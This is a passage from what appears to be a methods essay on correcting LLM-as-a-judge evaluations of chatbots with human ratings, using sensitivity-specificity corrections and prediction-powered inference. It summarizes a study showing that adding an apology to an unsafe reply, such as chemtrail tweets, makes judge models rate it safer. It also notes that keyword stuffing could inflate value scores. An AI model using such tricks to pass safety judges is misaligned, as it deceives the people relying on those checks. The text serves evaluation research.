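| Don't express emotions | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Don't defer to users who are wrong | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Don't flatter | 0.76 | 0.44 |

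Twenty replies per rule are too few for precise estimates, but two other judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also did much worse than people on flattery. A study of Schwartz values should likewise test its judge on each value, since a judge that rates preservation of nature reliably may be poor at rating humility.

Despite these disagreements, the choice of judge hardly changed which chatbots ranked best. GPT-5.4's kappa with people was only 0.44 in the second study, yet its ranking of 26 chatbots was nearly identical to Claude's (a rank correlation of at least 0.96). Violation rates varied so widely, from 14% to 67%, that errors on single replies mostly averaged out. But two judges can also produce the same ranking because they share a bias, so their agreement can't replace checking them against human ratings.

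### Agreement for the wrong reasons

An automatic judge can agree with people by relying on a clue that usually accompanies the right answer. Safe replies often begin with an apology, so a judge that only checks for apologies will often pick the same reply as a person who understands the danger.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether apologies sway automatic judges by adding one to the start of a reply and leaving the rest unchanged. In one example, a chatbot says it is sorry and can't respond, but then supplies the requested tweets about a chemtrail conspiracy. The two versions are equally unsafe, so a sound judge should call a tie or favor each equally often. GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the version with the apology safer. With GPT-4o as the judge, that version's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 83 percentage points.

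The effect was smaller when the judges compared replies from two different chatbots, as they would in practice. Adding apologies to one chatbot's replies changed its win rate by up to 15 points. Swapping the order of the replies had a larger effect, up to 29 points. Models that agreed more with people were not consistently less affected by either change. Combining three judges with opposite biases helped but didn't remove either effect.

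These were models from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to fool. The test is still worth copying because ordinary agreement figures can't reveal the problem. In a study of values, the name of a value could mislead a judge the way an apology does. A reply steered toward tradition will often contain the word "tradition", so a judge could agree well with people just by counting such words.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh anticipated this and told their judge that "A concept name can never increase the score by itself." To check whether a judge follows this instruction, researchers can take a reply that recommends skipping the family feast for a beach holiday, add the sentence "Tradition matters to many people", and compare the judge's scores for tradition with and without the addition. They can also give the two versions to separate groups of raters to learn whether the added sentence raises people's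 scores.

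## Correcting automatic scores with a few human ratings

A research team can have an automatic judge score every output, have people rate a random sample, and use their ratings to estimate the judge's error and correct for it. Even a flawed judge can be useful this way, so the team doesn't have to decide whether the judge is good enough to replace people, which is what the alternative annotator test is for.

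Automatic scores can need correcting even when they agree well with human ratings. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, shows this with six language models that scored 860 essays by students learning English. The models' average score had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters. The models' scores differed significantly between the four essay topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores did not (p = 0.47). The models had mainly overrated essays on one topic. When Arawjo corrected the scores using 30 human-rated essays per topic, the false finding disappeared. In 300 repetitions with different random essays, it reappeared 3.7% of the time.

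In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement between the judge and people was 0.80 to 0.90. This is probably because a judge with little random error has small biases that are consistent enough for a statistical test to detect.

### Sensitivity and specificity

For yes/no labels, the correction requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of items the raters labeled yes that the judge also labels yes, and specificity is the same share for no.

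Let θ be the true rate, meaning the share of all outputs that raters would accept. The judge says yes to some of these and, by mistake, to some of the others:

judge's rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

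In Jin and colleagues' study of control success, GPT-4o accepted 166 of the 172 outputs that a majority of raters accepted, and rejected 116 of the 128 that the majority rejected, so its sensitivity is 0.965 and its specificity is 0.906. If GPT-4o accepts 80% of a new batch, the corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.906 − 1) / 0.871, or about 81%. If it accepts 30%, the corrected rate is 24%. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate is about 73%. GPT-4o accepts too many outputs when the true rate is lower than that and too few when it is higher.

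The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one because sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. Its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)².

Here p is the judge's rate on n new outputs, q₁ is sensitivity, estimated from m₁ human yeses, and q₀ is specificity, estimated from m₀ human noes. With 1,000 new outputs, the 95% interval extends 2.5 points either side of GPT-4o's raw 80% and 4 points either side of the corrected 81%. Even with unlimited new outputs, the corrected interval would extend 2.8 points either side.

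The denominator makes weak judges expensive. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, it multiplies the standard error by five.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 outputs and 200 human labels. Intervals based on the judge's raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of the true rate where the judge's errors canceled out. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

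They also estimate that about 200 human labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points if this judge marks 30% of outputs yes. That case is easy because the corrected rate is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. If the judge marks 50% yes, the corrected rate is 33%, and their variance formula gives about 880 labels, split evenly between yeses and noes. Asking people directly about a random sample of outputs would take only about 340 labels for the same interval width.

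If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 before this correction can do better than using the same human labels directly. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the rated outputs, and it also works for scores on a scale. In its simplest form, the estimate is

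judge's average on all outputs + average of (human rating − judge's score) on the rated outputs.

Suppose an automatic judge scores 2,000 replies for security from 1 to 6, and its scores average 4.3. People rate a random 100 of them. On those 100, the judge's average is 4.4 and the human average is 3.9, so the judge scores 0.5 points too high. The corrected average for all 2,000 is 4.3 − 0.5 = 3.8. The human ratings alone would have given 3.9, but the judge's higher average on those 100 replies suggests that they were slightly stronger on security than the rest.

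This saves human labels only if the judge's scores follow the human ones closely enough. The table shows how many ratings a human-only study would need to be as precise as the corrected estimate, assuming the judge's scores and the human ratings have equal variance.

| Correlation between judge and human ratings | Simple version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 233 | 255 |
| 0.48 | 96 | 128 |
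| 0.30 | 72 | 109 |

When the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.80 with human ratings, 100 human ratings give as precise an estimate as 233 would without the judge. At 0.48, the correlation Poole and Jahanbakhsh found for value expression, the simple version is slightly worse than ignoring the judge, because the judge adds more noise than it removes. At 0.30, it is clearly worse.

The tuned version avoids this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight λ, which is smaller for weaker judges. With the best λ, m human ratings out of N scored outputs are worth

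m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

ratings, where ρ is the correlation. Savings also require many more scored outputs than rated ones. If the team had only 150 replies in all, its 100 ratings would be worth 127 even with the best judge in the table.

Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between a judge's scores and human ratings, and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. In simulations, a judge at 0.4 made a set of human labels as informative as a set about one and a half times as large. Many judges would fall short of the recommended level. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot replies. If each side won about half the time, the squared correlation is about 0.13.

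Disagreement among raters also limits how many human ratings an automatic judge can replace. If two people's ratings of the same replies have a correlation of 0.20, even a judge that matched their shared view perfectly would make 100 human ratings only as informative as about 123 without the judge.

The λ has to be estimated from the rated outputs, so it is unreliable when there are few of them. *Regression for the Mean* (Eyre and Madras, 2024) found that the tuned version can then do worse than human labels alone. This may have happened in a test in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which corrected two judges on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the human votes on each pair (41 to 49 votes). The sensitivity-specificity correction gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which are useless in practice. The tuned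 version's intervals were much narrower, at 27 to 30 points, but 45 human votes alone would give an interval about 25 points wide.

Results were better in machine translation. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 95% intervals based only on a language model's scores contained the true difference between two translation systems about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone. The saving in human labels depends on how well the model's score differences between the two systems' outputs correlate with the human score differences. The share of labels saved is roughly the square of that correlation, so a correlation of 0.63 saves about 40%.

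### When the judge's errors change

Prediction-powered inference requires the rated outputs to be a random sample of the outputs whose scores it corrects. The sensitivity-specificity correction can use ratings from an earlier study, as in the GPT-4o example, if the judge's two error rates have stayed the same.

GPT-4o answered yes for 178 of Jin and colleagues' 300 outputs, and the raters' majority answered yes for 172, so prediction-powered inference would subtract two percentage points from GPT-4o's rate. If GPT-4o answered yes for 80% of a new batch, this correction would give 78%, while the other formula would give 81%. If GPT-4o's error rates haven't changed, 81% is right, because the new batch has a larger share of good outputs, so GPT-4o wrongly rejects a larger share of the batch and wrongly accepts a smaller one.

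But error rates can easily change with a new steering method. Suppose the new method adds the word "tradition" to its replies, and this lowers GPT-4o's specificity from 0.91 to 0.70. If half the replies really express tradition, GPT-4o will label 63% as expressing it. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives 62%, which is 12 points too high, and you couldn't detect the problem from GPT-4o's scores alone.

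*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a more serious failure with real data. Two judges marked Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows the estimates of its lead.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Sensitivity and specificity shared between models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
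| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels per model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Sharing the error rates made the raw error much worse, and the true values fell well outside the 95% intervals. For Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones. Prediction-powered inference did get the direction right, but its estimates were about 10 points too high.

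Fiedler recommends reporting that quantity for each model, and the difference between models with its interval. Sharing a correction between models can be unsafe even when the difference is small. On math questions, the intervals for the difference included zero, but the shared correction produced a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

The safer design is to have people rate a random sample of outputs from every method. Arawjo suggests at least 30 per method. The team should use different outputs to adjust the judge's prompt, because a judge tuned on the rated sample will look more accurate there than it is elsewhere.

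A claim about a single value also needs its own sample of human ratings. In Jin and colleagues' data, human raters answered yes for about 17 outputs and no for about 13 per value, on average. Even if GPT-4o had also answered yes for all 17 in the case of tradition, its true sensitivity for that value could be as low as about 80%.

### Corrected toward whom?

Both corrections move the judge's score toward the raters' pooled label, whether or not that label is right. Suppose 10 of 100 rated replies resemble the advice to join a risky cybersecurity start-up. The raters all think these replies express security, but the judge applies Schwartz's definition and labels them as not expressing it. If the raters and the judge agree on the other 90 replies, prediction-powered inference will add 10 points to the judge's rate, which was already correct.

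The result also depends on who the raters are, so any reweighting by group has to come before the correction. Standard confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of raters. Lee and colleagues assume that raters don't disagree or that some rule settles their disagreements, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* doesn't model disagreement either. Jin and colleagues' three raters said yes to 167, 179 and 173 of the 300 outputs. Prediction-powered inference would lower GPT-4o's rate by 3.7 points if the first rater set the standard, but raise it by 0.3 if the second did. These raters agreed unusually well, so the choice of rater could matter much more in other studies. Using more raters and a bootstrap that resamples them would give an interval that better reflects this uncertainty.

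### When no single label is defensible

Some replies have no single correct label, so correcting automatic scores to match a majority vote can be misleading. Suppose ten people rate each of 100 replies from two steering methods.

| Method | Votes | Average share of yes votes | Success rate by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All yes on 60 replies, all no on 40 | 60% | 60% |
| B | Six yes and four no on every reply | 60% | 100% |

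If the researchers correct the judge toward the majority label, method B will appear to succeed every time, even though four in ten people disagree with that label on every reply.

The average share of yes votes is easier to defend. It estimates how often a person from this pool of raters would say yes to a reply, and that rate exists even when the reply has no correct label. Prediction-powered inference can estimate the rate from one rating per reply.

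But the average is the same for both methods, so researchers should also report how the votes were distributed. For yes/no questions, that means how many replies had each split, from unanimous to even, and for a scale, how often raters gave each score. Researchers should also publish the individual ratings so others can pool them differently.

Measuring how divided people are on a single reply takes many raters. With only three raters per reply, method B's replies would get a unanimous vote 28% of the time by chance and look less disputed than they are. Even with 20 raters, the share of yes votes for one reply has a standard error of 11 percentage points. A team with a limited budget could collect 20 or more ratings for each of a few dozen randomly chosen replies to estimate this division, and one rating for each of several hundred others to correct the judge's average.
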